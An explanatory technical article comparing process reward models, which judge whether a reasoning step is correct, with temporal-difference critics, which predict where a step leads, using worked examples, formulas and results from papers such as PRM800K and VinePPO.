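# Process reward models and temporal-difference critics: judging a reasoning step versus predicting where it leads

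## Steps, rewards and values in training a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning in steps before answering. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and an algorithm makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. Checking only the final answer gives little information about the steps before it, so researchers have also built models that score individual steps. A process reward model, in the original sense of the term, judges whether a step is correct. A temporal-difference critic, an older reinforcement learning method, predicts how much reward will follow from the point the solution has reached. The two can score the same step in opposite ways, even in a two-line solution.

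The problem is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms. The model writes:

1. The digit 6 appears in both numbers, so cancel it.
2. That leaves 1/4.

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s, which gives 1/4. The answer is right, but only by luck, because cancelling digits this way is invalid and would turn 16/63 into 1/3. A teacher marking the working would give the first step no marks. Somebody betting on the final answer would give it nearly full marks, because a model that has just cancelled the 6s will almost certainly write 1/4 next.

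Real models produce correct answers with flawed working often enough to matter. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. On grade-school word problems, one of their models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone had a trace error of about 20%. The human raters disagreed a good deal, so the figure is 8% if both raters must flag a step and 32% if one is enough. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked correct-answer solutions from a newer model by hand and found that flawed working became more common as the problems got harder.

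### A solution as a series of actions

Reinforcement learning needs a state, an action and a reward. Uesato and colleagues treated each step of a solution as one action, and Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, wrote the same set-up down formally. Call the problem $x$ and the steps $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_H$. The state before step $h$ is the prefix, meaning the problem plus everything written so far:

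$$s_h = (x, a_1, \dots, a_{h-1})$$

The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the model's probability distribution over next steps $a$ given a prefix $s$. Transitions are deterministic, since the next state is always the old prefix with the new step added. The outcome reward $R$ comes only at the end, and is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

Researchers choose where one step ends and the next begins. Setlur and colleagues split the text at line breaks. Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, let a step be anything from a single token (a word or piece of a word) to a whole segment of text. Here, a step is about one line.

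A single reward at the end of a solution creates a credit problem because it doesn't show which steps were right or wrong. A twenty-line solution that earns 0 may have one bad line or several. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) points out that a model trained to score solutions from final results has to work out for itself where a wrong solution went wrong. The paper adds that most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" label teaches the model little. A reward of 1 can also go to a solution with an invalid step. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, so that step is rewarded along with the rest of the solution.

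### Value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning divides the credit by asking how each step changed the prospects. The value of a prefix is the reward to expect if a stated policy carries on from it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s]$$

The action value is the reward to expect after taking a particular step from that prefix and then following the policy:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s, a]$$

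The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

General treatments add a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners who train language models normally leave it out. With no discount and a reward of 0 or 1, $V$ is the probability that the solution ends correctly, as Besta and colleagues explain.

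Take the fraction again, and suppose the policy opens in one of three ways. The numbers are invented.

| First step | Probability under the policy | Chance of a correct ending, $Q$ | Advantage, $Q - V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both numbers by 16 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Cancel the 6s | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Divide both numbers by 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The value of the bare problem is the average of the $Q$ column, weighted by how often the policy takes each step: $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Dividing by 16 and dividing by 4 are both valid steps, but this policy sometimes makes an arithmetic error when dividing by 16, and half the time it divides by 4 it stops at 4/16, which is not in lowest terms. The only invalid step has the highest advantage, $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

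The advantages along one solution add up neatly. A step leads to exactly one new prefix, so the action value of any step but the last is the value of the prefix it produces, and the last step's action value is the reward itself. Summing the differences leaves

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\pi(s_h, a_h) = R - V^\pi(x)$$

The credit given to the steps of any correct solution to the fraction problem therefore adds up to 0.2, however good or bad the working is. The solution that cancels digits gets all 0.2 on its first line. A solution that divides by 4 and then divides again gets −0.3 for the first step and +0.5 for the second. This completely solves the credit problem without considering whether any step is valid.

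The advantage in this example depends on the policy $\pi$ as well as the step. If the policy learns to finish the problem after dividing by 4, the $Q$ of that step rises towards 1, but cancelling the 6s is wrong under any policy. This single problem also makes digit-cancelling look better than it is. Over a whole training set of fractions, digit-cancelling mostly fails and its average advantage is negative, so a policy that generalises will learn to avoid it. Training on advantages does not remove bad steps that reliably lead to correct answers.

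### How an advantage changes the policy

A policy gradient method turns these numbers into a change in the model. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters. For each step the model has sampled, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A^\pi(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes step $a$ more likely after prefix $s$. The advantage sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. When the toy policy cancels the 6s, the update towards repeating that step is twice as strong as the update for dividing by 16. When it divides by 4, the update makes that step less likely, even though the operation is valid.

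Lambert lists several quantities that can stand where $A$ stands in the formula. The crudest is the final reward itself. Then every step of a successful solution gets a push of size 1, the steps of a failed solution get none, and learning works on average but with a great deal of noise. The usual remedy is a baseline, a number $b(s)$ that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. So long as the baseline depends on the prefix and not on the step chosen, it leaves the average update alone, because the probabilities of all possible next steps must sum to 1:

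$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The value $V(s)$ is the natural baseline to subtract from the reward. It is 0.8 at the start of the fraction problem, so a right answer counts as +0.2 and a wrong one as −0.8.

Some algorithms don't use a value model. One that Lambert describes, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, samples several solutions to the same problem and uses the average reward of the others as each solution's baseline, so every token in a solution gets the same weight. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a separate network to estimate $V$ and can give each token a different weight. Solutions that begin by cancelling the 6s earn 1.0 on average, which is 0.2 above the baseline of 0.8, and that difference is the step's advantage. Training on final answers alone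 therefore already favours the step by 0.2 on average, and an accurate critic provides the same preference with less noise.

### Three sources for a step score

In practice nobody knows $V$ or $Q$ exactly, and nobody has a perfect judge of mathematical correctness either. Researchers work with three substitutes.

A human step label records a person's judgement of a step. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 of these labels across 75,000 solutions, marking each step positive, negative or neutral. A Monte Carlo label is based on how often a model reaches the right answer when it completes the solution several times from that step. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step. A critic is a network trained alongside the policy to estimate the value function $V$. A temporal-difference critic learns partly from its own estimates for later states, which is called bootstrapping.

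The step that cancels the 6s has a negative human label but a Monte Carlo label of eight out of eight. An accurate critic gives 0.8 before the step and 1.0 after it. Researchers usually collect Monte Carlo labels as a cheap replacement for human ones. On this step, however, the Monte Carlo label agrees with the critic, because it is defined as the share of successful completions, which is an estimate of $Q$.

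### What a score predicts and what people do with it

A step score has at least four uses, and its training target does not determine how it is used. Papers often fail to distinguish the target from the use, but Lightman and colleagues kept them separate. They used "process supervision" to mean the feedback that the scoring model receives. They never trained the solution-writing model on the resulting scores, which they described as a natural next step that they had deliberately left out.

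**Ranking finished solutions.** The solver writes many complete solutions, and the step scores are used to pick one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct, and choosing by that product solved 78% of a representative set of competition problems. Whether multiplying makes sense depends on what the scores predict. Zhang and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo scores are successive forecasts of the same event, a correct ending, so they shouldn't be multiplied. Three forecasts of 0.9 do not imply a 73% chance, and the last forecast already accounts for the whole solution. In their tests, the last score worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on human or AI judgements.

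Step scores can guide search by ranking unfinished solutions. In beam search, the solver proposes several next steps from each of a few prefixes, and the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring results. Setlur and colleagues give a case in which ranking by $Q$ mistakenly favors a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 over one that raises it by 0.20, because the first started from a more promising prefix. Scores can also determine where to restart a solution. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) cut a doubtful solution at its first weak step and sample new endings from there. Together with a rule for stopping early, this used up to a third fewer tokens than always writing sixteen solutions.

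When a step's score is used as a reward, the policy learns to produce steps that score well. Uesato and colleagues did this by sampling 96 candidate steps at each point, keeping the one their process reward model scored highest, and then training the policy to imitate the resulting solutions. Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of their step score to the outcome reward.

PPO normally uses the critic's value estimate as a baseline, subtracting it from the return. Any function of the prefix, even a human rating of the steps so far, could serve as a baseline without biasing the gradient, but it reduces noise only to the extent that it predicts the reward still to come.

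The last two uses give the forecast opposite signs. Suppose a model forecasts a 0.9 chance of success from some prefix. If the trainer adds that forecast as a reward, the policy gains 0.9 for reaching the prefix, whatever happens next. If the trainer subtracts it as a baseline, a solution that goes on to succeed gets 0.1 from that point and one that fails gets −0.9. A forecast that is too high pushes the policy toward that prefix when used as a reward, but as a baseline it only adds noise and leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the algorithm subtracts it from the actual final reward.

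### Two meanings of "process reward model"

Papers use the term "process reward model" for two kinds of score, one judging whether a step is correct and the other predicting whether it will lead to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues trained their model to predict whether the steps so far are correct, and Lightman and colleagues did much the same for each step. Zhang and colleagues also use the term for the correctness of the current step. They call a model that estimates the chance of a right answer later a value model, and argue that training a process reward model on Monte Carlo labels in effect turns it into one. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) also defines the score as the probability that a step is correct, but criticizes such a score for giving no guidance about the path ahead. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and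 colleagues (2026) also use the term for step correctness, but acknowledge in a footnote that other papers mean something closer to a value function.

Li and colleagues define a step's quality as the probability that the final answer will be correct given everything up to that step, rather than labelling the step correct or incorrect in isolation. *AgentPRM* (2025), which deals with models that carry out tasks over many actions, redefines process reward around the action value, which it calls promise, and a measure of progress between steps. *TDRM* (2025) describes process reward modelling in general as learning a value function. Setlur and colleagues go furthest, arguing that a process reward *should* measure advantage, since a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer.

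A few authors define a process reward model by its form. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines it as any function that splits a solution into pieces and assigns a number to each, with a model that scores only the whole solution as a trivial case. Lambert applies the term to any model whose training loss uses a label for each step, even when the labels come from sampled completions. Besta and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reserving "reward model" for a model that scores one step and "value model" for one that scores the path starting there.

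The name "outcome reward model" misleads in the other direction, because it suggests that the model only scores finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be correct. According to Lambert, such a model differs from a critic mainly in where its training targets come from. The outcome model learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, while the critic learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, so its targets change as the policy does.

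This confusion has practical consequences. When Zhang and colleagues compared process reward models trained on different labels, the one trained on human labels was clearly better at finding the first wrong step, while the one trained on their own Monte Carlo labels was slightly better at picking a correct answer out of eight. A claim that "process reward models" detect bad reasoning, or improve accuracy, may be true of one and false of the other, so anyone using the term needs to say where the labels came from.

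## What a human step label says

A human step label records whether a step meets a standard that somebody set in advance, and so whether the solver should have written it. The label $c(s, a)$ depends only on the step and what came before it, so a rater's verdict should stay the same however much better the model becomes at finishing from there. A value predicts where the step leads, so it changes with the policy.

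This holds for the label, but less reliably for a model trained to imitate it, because the model has learned from one solver's writing and may misjudge another's. Some step scores also mix judging a step with predicting where it leads. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts step rewards into correctness-based, value-based and potential-based kinds. Its correctness-based group includes a reward that combines a judge's assessment of the step's logic with the step's similarity to the final response. Human raters also look ahead under both of the labelling rules that started this line of work.

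### The first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues gave each rater a word problem, the dataset's reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if it made the correct solution impossible to reach "without undoing that step". Every step before the first major mistake got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect". A step's label therefore shows whether the solution contains a major mistake up to and including that step.

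The second half of the definition rules out a step that states nothing false but commits the solution to the wrong plan, such as setting out to find a total when the question asks for a difference. A step passes this half if a correct solution can still follow, however unlikely the current policy is to write one. Dividing 16 and 64 by 4 passes, even though the toy policy stops at 4/16 half the time. When it does stop there, the rater would mark the error at the line that gives 4/16 as the final answer. Cancelling the 6s leads to the correct answer, 1/4, and fails only because it relies on a false rule of arithmetic.

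Applying the rule took some skill. Only 21 of 91 candidates qualified by finding the agreed first mistake in at least three of four test solutions. Uesato and colleagues later dropped four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with the others, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The remaining raters agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. This slightly overstates their agreement, because Uesato and colleagues had used the same problems to decide which raters to drop.

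Agreement was weaker on solutions with the right answer. There, raters agreed 87% of the time on whether the working was sound, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34, against 0.915 for locating the first mistake. These figures imply that two people marking at random, at the same pass rates, would have agreed about 80% of the time. One rater failed a solution that Uesato and colleagues considered correct, because a blank line came before the final answer. They attribute the weaker agreement to mistakes being subtler when the answer is right. Raters therefore agree least on the only solutions where their verdict can contradict the answer check.

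### Positive, neutral and negative

Lightman and colleagues released their step labels as a dataset called PRM800K. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 working on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A step is labeled neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to check, and positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is labeled negative. The paper's main text describes neutral more loosely, as a label for ambiguous steps, including poor suggestions that are technically valid.

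Lightman and colleagues gave raters the correct final answer but no reference solution. They supplied the answer because it can help raters notice their own misunderstandings, and withheld the solution so that raters wouldn't favour one route to the answer. Uesato's raters also knew the correct final answer.

Under the more detailed written instructions for raters, a positive step should take no more than about thirty seconds to verify. A step that takes pencil and paper to check is negative, even if it is true, because the solver didn't explain it well enough. A step can be positive even when it begins an approach that fails, provided a smart person might reasonably have tried it. Raters therefore judge progress by whether the attempt was sensible, and a sensible attempt can still lower the chance of a right answer.

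The same kind of line can also get a different label later in a solution. If the problem is to find the last digit of $2^{10000}$, a solver who lists $2^1 = 2$, $2^2 = 4$, $2^3 = 8$ and so on earns positive labels at first. Somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, raters should switch to neutral even though the lines are still correct, because by then the solver ought to have noticed that the last digits repeat. The label depends on what a competent person would have done by that point, not on how likely this solver is to spot the pattern.

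Errors of omission are hard to label when each line is judged separately. In another example from the instructions, the solver factors $x^2 + x = 0$ into $x(x+1) = 0$, then writes that if $x$ is not 0, dividing by $x$ gives $x + 1 = 0$. Both lines are acceptable. The solver then answers $x = -1$, omitting $x = 0$, so the final line gets the negative label. A forecast of success would drop one line earlier, at the division, if this solver often forgets the case $x = 0$.

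### From step labels to a solution score

Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model to predict one label token after the last token of each step. Training maximised the log-likelihood of the labels that the raters had chosen. Gadetsky and colleagues write out a two-label version of the objective. Let $p_h$ be the model's probability that step $h$ is correct, given the problem and the solution up to and including that step. If the first wrong step is step $j$, the solution contributes

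$$\log(1 - p_j) + \sum_{h<j} \log p_h$$

and if there is no wrong step, it contributes the sum of $\log p_h$ over all the steps.

The formula leaves out steps after the first error. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling there partly to limit the labelling work and partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. On a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, and on a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues give a more basic reason. Once a solution has gone wrong, "correct" becomes ambiguous, because a later step may follow perfectly from a false premise.

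Stopping at the first error also explains why Lightman and colleagues could multiply the step probabilities. Their model learned $p_h$ only from steps whose predecessors had all passed, so $p_h$ estimates the chance that step $h$ is correct given that the earlier ones are. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(\text{no wrong step}) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} p_h$$

Uesato's labels instead describe all the steps so far, so the score after the last step already estimates whether the whole solution is sound. Multiplying the scores would count the early steps repeatedly. Lightman and colleagues note that their product of step scores slightly disfavours long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.98 each give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67.

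*Let's Verify Step by Step* compares two ways to treat neutral steps, as positive or as negative, and two ways to score a solution, by the product of its steps' correctness probabilities or by the lowest of them. It tests all four combinations on 500 held-out problems, using each combination to pick one of 1,860 solutions per problem.

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
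| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst rules differ by four problems out of 500. Lightman and colleagues used the best one, the product with neutral counted as positive, for the rest of the paper.

### What the PRM800K experiments tested

For most of the labelling, Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but got a high score from their current process reward model, because the model must have scored at least one step wrongly. They collected these labels in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. In this main phase, only 13% of solutions ended correctly, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because a solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake.

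The resulting model picked correct answers more often than majority voting or an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It also led on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths. Choosing from 100 solutions to each question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

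The outcome model's training set was ten times larger and contained different solutions, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran further experiments on much smaller models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model to label every step. They counted a step as wrong if the model gave a negative label a probability above 20%. When the training solutions were the same, step labels produced better results than outcome labels at every dataset size they tested.

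The paper's best-known efficiency figure also comes from these smaller models. Active learning, which here meant selecting convincing wrong solutions for labelling, was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. Lightman and colleagues estimated this by comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, and the model with the most actively selected data fell slightly below its line. When they tried to retrain the selecting model as labels came in, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose. The 2.6 figure measures how well one model learns from another model's labels, and they couldn't afford to repeat the experiment with human labellers.

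The solver got no reinforcement learning in any of these experiments, only a short round of fine-tuning that taught it to write one step per line. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), can suggest otherwise because it describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and presents this as directly training a chain of thought that people endorse. The idea that a solver trained on the step scores would reason in ways people endorse was a prediction that these experiments did not test.

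### Reasonable steps that go nowhere

In the first phase of data collection, which produced about 5% of PRM800K, step labels partly determined how a solution continued. The solver proposed several next steps, raters labelled each one, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none were positive. If every proposal was negative, the rater could write a step instead. Solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress", or in negative steps that needed constant correction. Lightman and colleagues then switched to labelling complete solutions written in advance.

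They report this as a practical nuisance and don't say how often it happened, but the solutions stalled even though the rule took a positive step whenever there was one. Counting neutral steps as positive removes that preference, because restating the problem then scores as well as finding the key substitution. Uesato and colleagues note that a policy maximising their process score would typically choose the step least likely to introduce a mistake. Repeating the question carries almost no risk of a mistake, but its advantage is close to zero because it barely changes the chance of success.

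This weakness has little effect on the ranking of finished solutions, because every candidate has already reached an answer and a few lines that make no progress do little harm. The near-tie among the four scoring rules is therefore weak evidence about whether the progress label would matter in training a solver.

*PRMBench* (2025) tests for redundancy directly by inserting unnecessary steps into correct solutions. An open 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K scored 53.8 overall and 49.1 on redundancy, its lowest category. Its scores on two other kinds of error were within a point of its redundancy score, so its weakness was not limited to unnecessary steps.

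### A language model as the rater

Developers can also have a language model label the steps, using the instructions written for human raters. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model check every step of 860,000 solutions. These labels are still prescriptive, because the model applies a written standard and does not sample how the solution might continue. Their accuracy relative to human and Monte Carlo labels is a separate question.

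Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, adapted the PRM800K criteria for subjects such as law, biology and philosophy. They asked a judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to sort steps into good, OK and bad and to report the first bad one. Good and OK steps both got a label of 1, so these labels also don't distinguish progress from padding. The judge found no bad step in 36,935 of the 84,098 solutions.

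Zeng and colleagues hand-checked a sample drawn from 30 questions. They agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had failed. Then they removed the correct answer and the definitions of good, OK and bad from the prompt. Agreement on the first group fell to 7%, meaning the judge now found fault with nearly all the solutions that people had accepted. On the second group it fell only to 62%. Because they removed both things at once, the test can't separate the effect of the definitions from that of the answer. If most of the agreement came from knowing the answer, these step labels depend more on the outcome than their wording suggests.

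Some newer rubrics put padding in a separate category. The judge prompt in *ChainPrune* (2026) has separate classes for valid, faulty and redundant steps, and for failed attempts at self-correction. The judge sees up to three steps on either side of the one it is marking, so it can take into account what the solver did next. The prompt in *ATTNPO* (2026) sorts steps mainly by whether they advance the solution, not by whether they are correct. Checking a result that is already right usually counts as redundant, and so does an erroneous step that gets nowhere. A PRM800K rater would have had to fail the erroneous step. Two prescriptive labels for the same step can therefore differ because they are based on different standards, even when neither is a forecast.

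Progress is also hard to judge consistently. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label the steps of models that search for documents before answering. The research team agreed with its labels 84% of the time on 50 solutions. A frontier model then audited the labels, and its agreement with them (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches. It was only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether the text added "new useful information". That is close to chance, though the figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

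Rules for judging correctness are becoming stricter for difficult mathematics. The 52 annotators for *Hard2Verify* (2025), most with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution. They had to fail any step derived from an earlier wrong one, even if its own logic was sound. This rule settles how to label steps that depend on an error, a question Gadetsky and colleagues avoid by stopping at the first error. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) prompts an AI judge to read from the beginning, stop at the first error, and count an unjustified leap as an error. By contrast, Uesato's raters had no explicit instruction to penalise gaps in an argument.

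Judging a step requires knowledge of the standard it should meet. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-checking agent on a small set of proofs that experts had already classified as valid or invalid. The agent accepted some flawed proofs that presented false specialist claims in a rigorous-looking form. Checking the logic line by line couldn't make up for the underlying model's lack of knowledge of the field's conventions, such as properties that specialists take certain objects to have by default.

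Gadetsky and colleagues use neither a written standard nor correct answers. They insert a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measure how probable a language model finds that sequence of signs. The label is the position of the minus sign in the most probable sequence. Scoring several solutions together improves location of the first error by up to 15 percentage points over scoring each alone. However, the joint score could be spuriously high when every solution in the batch had its error at the same step, so they had to correct for this. The standard here is whatever the language model learned about correct reasoning during its earlier training, which a rater cannot look up.

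Another approach breaks the standard into a checklist, or rubric. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises earlier rubric methods for adding all the items into one score per solution, which penalises good steps in failed solutions and reinforces bad steps in successful ones. It instead attaches each item to the step it concerns. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a further move from steps to individual tokens, because a requirement may concern only a few words of a step. It also covers a method that applies rubric rewards only to solutions with correct answers, so a step's reward again depends on the outcome.

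*FaithMed* (2026) applies a rubric to medical reasoning and uses the marks in training. The rubric items depend on what the model is doing. For example, a search is marked on how well it acquires evidence, and a final answer on how well it assesses the case. The training algorithm then compares each step's marks with those of other steps taken in similar circumstances. The paper calls the result a process advantage, although it contains no forecast of the outcome. The result still depends on the policy, because a search that earns the same marks as before gets a smaller reward once the model's other searches have improved.

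## What a temporal-difference critic predicts

A critic is trained only on prefixes and the rewards that followed them, with no standard for judging individual steps. An invalid step therefore lowers its estimate only if solutions containing such steps tend to end with low rewards.

### From the Bellman equation to an update

The reward still to come from a prefix is the reward for the next step plus everything that comes after it. Averaging over the steps the policy might take gives the Bellman equation:

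$$V^\pi(s_h) = \mathbb{E}_{a_h \sim \pi}\big[r_h + V^\pi(s_{h+1})\big]$$

Here $r_h$ is the reward for step $h$, which is 0 for every step but the last, and the value after the last step is 0. The true value function satisfies this equation exactly. A critic's estimate $V$ usually doesn't, and the temporal-difference (TD) error measures the mismatch on one sampled step:

$$\delta_h = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h)$$

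Neuroscientists use the same quantity to model dopamine signals. If the critic is exact, the errors average out to zero at every prefix. If it isn't, the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new evidence:

$$V(s_h) \leftarrow V(s_h) + \eta\,\delta_h$$

This rule is TD(0). A neural network critic learns in much the same way, by gradient descent on the squared TD error, with the next estimate $V(s_{h+1})$ treated as a constant. The critic is bootstrapping, because the target includes one of its own estimates.

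In this example, a four-step solution always earns a reward of 1. All values start at 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the algorithm updates the prefixes' values in order, from the bare problem $s_1$ to $s_4$, the prefix before the last step. A Monte Carlo target uses the final reward in place of the next prefix's estimated value.

| | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | $V(s_3)$ | $V(s_4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0), after one pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
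| TD(0), after two passes | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| TD(0), after three passes | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Monte Carlo, after one pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under TD(0), the reward's effect moves back one step per pass, so the value of the problem before any reasoning steps doesn't change until the fourth pass. With Monte Carlo targets, every value moves halfway to 1 on the first pass.

Monte Carlo looks better here partly because the outcome never varies. If a prefix instead leads to a correct answer half the time, its Monte Carlo target is 0 on some attempts and 1 on others. The TD target varies less because it is the estimate for the next prefix, which may already reflect many earlier attempts. But any error in that estimate carries over into the target.

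### The dial between them

Most algorithms use a mixture. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed the standard one while training simulated robots to walk. Without a discount factor, their estimate of a step's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_h = \delta_h + \lambda\,\delta_{h+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{h+2} + \dots$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate TD error counts. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate estimates cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum is $R - V(s_h)$, the final reward minus the baseline. Adding $V(s_h)$ back to $\hat{A}_h$ gives a training target for the critic itself. With $\lambda = 0.5$, one pass over the four-step chain would produce values of 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, if the algorithm computes all the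 targets before changing any value.

### A forecast about one policy

PPO refits the critic after every batch of attempts so that its predictions keep up with the changing policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the reward model, which stays fixed to keep the objective stable. In the fraction problem, the accurate estimate after dividing both numbers by 4 rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the policy learns to finish the reduction.

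General mathematical skill is a poor substitute for knowing the policy. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate how likely an 8-billion-parameter policy was to succeed from various partial solutions. Its mean squared error was 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt included details such as the policy's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic given the same details and trained on the policy's results had an error of 0.051. GPT-5 may well be better at judging whether a step is valid, but the chance of success also depends on which mistakes the policy will make later.

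A critic that stops learning goes out of date as the policy changes. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a critic from an ordinary PPO run, froze it and used its calibrated estimate as the only reward for further training. The policy at first did better than under PPO with the real answer check, but it later lost the gain, possibly because the frozen critic was still predicting the results of an earlier policy.

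### When the critic is wrong

When the critic's estimates are used to compute the advantage, an error in the baseline $V(s_h)$ doesn't change the expected gradient, because the baseline depends only on the prefix. The bootstrapped estimate $V(s_{h+1})$ also depends on which step the policy took, so an error there can favour one step over another, and collecting more attempts doesn't remove that bias.

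Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda = 1$ gives an unbiased gradient even if the critic is inaccurate, whereas a lower $\lambda$ introduces bias in that case. They consider bias more harmful than noise because a biased algorithm can converge to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

Suppose a solution already contains an error that the critic has not detected. The critic values the prefix at 0.8, but the prefix's true value is 0.1. With probability 0.2, the policy's next step points out the error, and the policy then succeeds half the time. Otherwise it carries on and always fails. The critic correctly gives 0.5 once the error has been pointed out, but still gives 0.8 if the policy carries on.

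| Next step | True advantage | Score with $\lambda = 0$ | Average score with full returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the error | +0.4 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 |
| Carry on | −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the useful step gets the lower score, so the policy learns to point out errors less often. Full returns make both scores 0.7 too low, but the useful step still scores 0.5 higher, as it does with the true advantages. For a policy choosing between two steps with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the average update towards the first is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference between their scores. Taking the useful step as the first, with $p(1-p) = 0.16$, this product is $0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.08$ with full returns, the same as with the true advantages, and $0.16 \times (-0.3) = -0.048$ with $\lambda = 0$.

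At intermediate settings, the result depends on how long the critic's estimate fails to reflect the error. If the reward arrives $n$ steps after this choice and the estimate stays at 0.8 until then, carrying on scores $-0.8\lambda^n$ on average. This is below −0.3 only if $\lambda^n$ exceeds 0.375, so at $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, the order is wrong from $n = 20$ onwards. Most language-model implementations treat each token as an action, so 20 steps is about one line of working.

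### How accurate PPO's critics are

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked PPO's critic against the policy's actual results. For each step in a sample of solutions, they had the policy write 256 endings and took the share that were correct as the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the proportion of critic estimates within 0.05 of that value started low and rose to about 65% during training.

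The estimates also got worse towards the end of a solution, even though there was less left to predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorisation for opening steps because they closely resemble the training data, while later steps vary more.

The critic was even worse at comparing steps. For most of training, when the policy proposed five next steps from the same prefix, the critic gave the best one its highest estimate about 20% of the time, roughly what chance would give.

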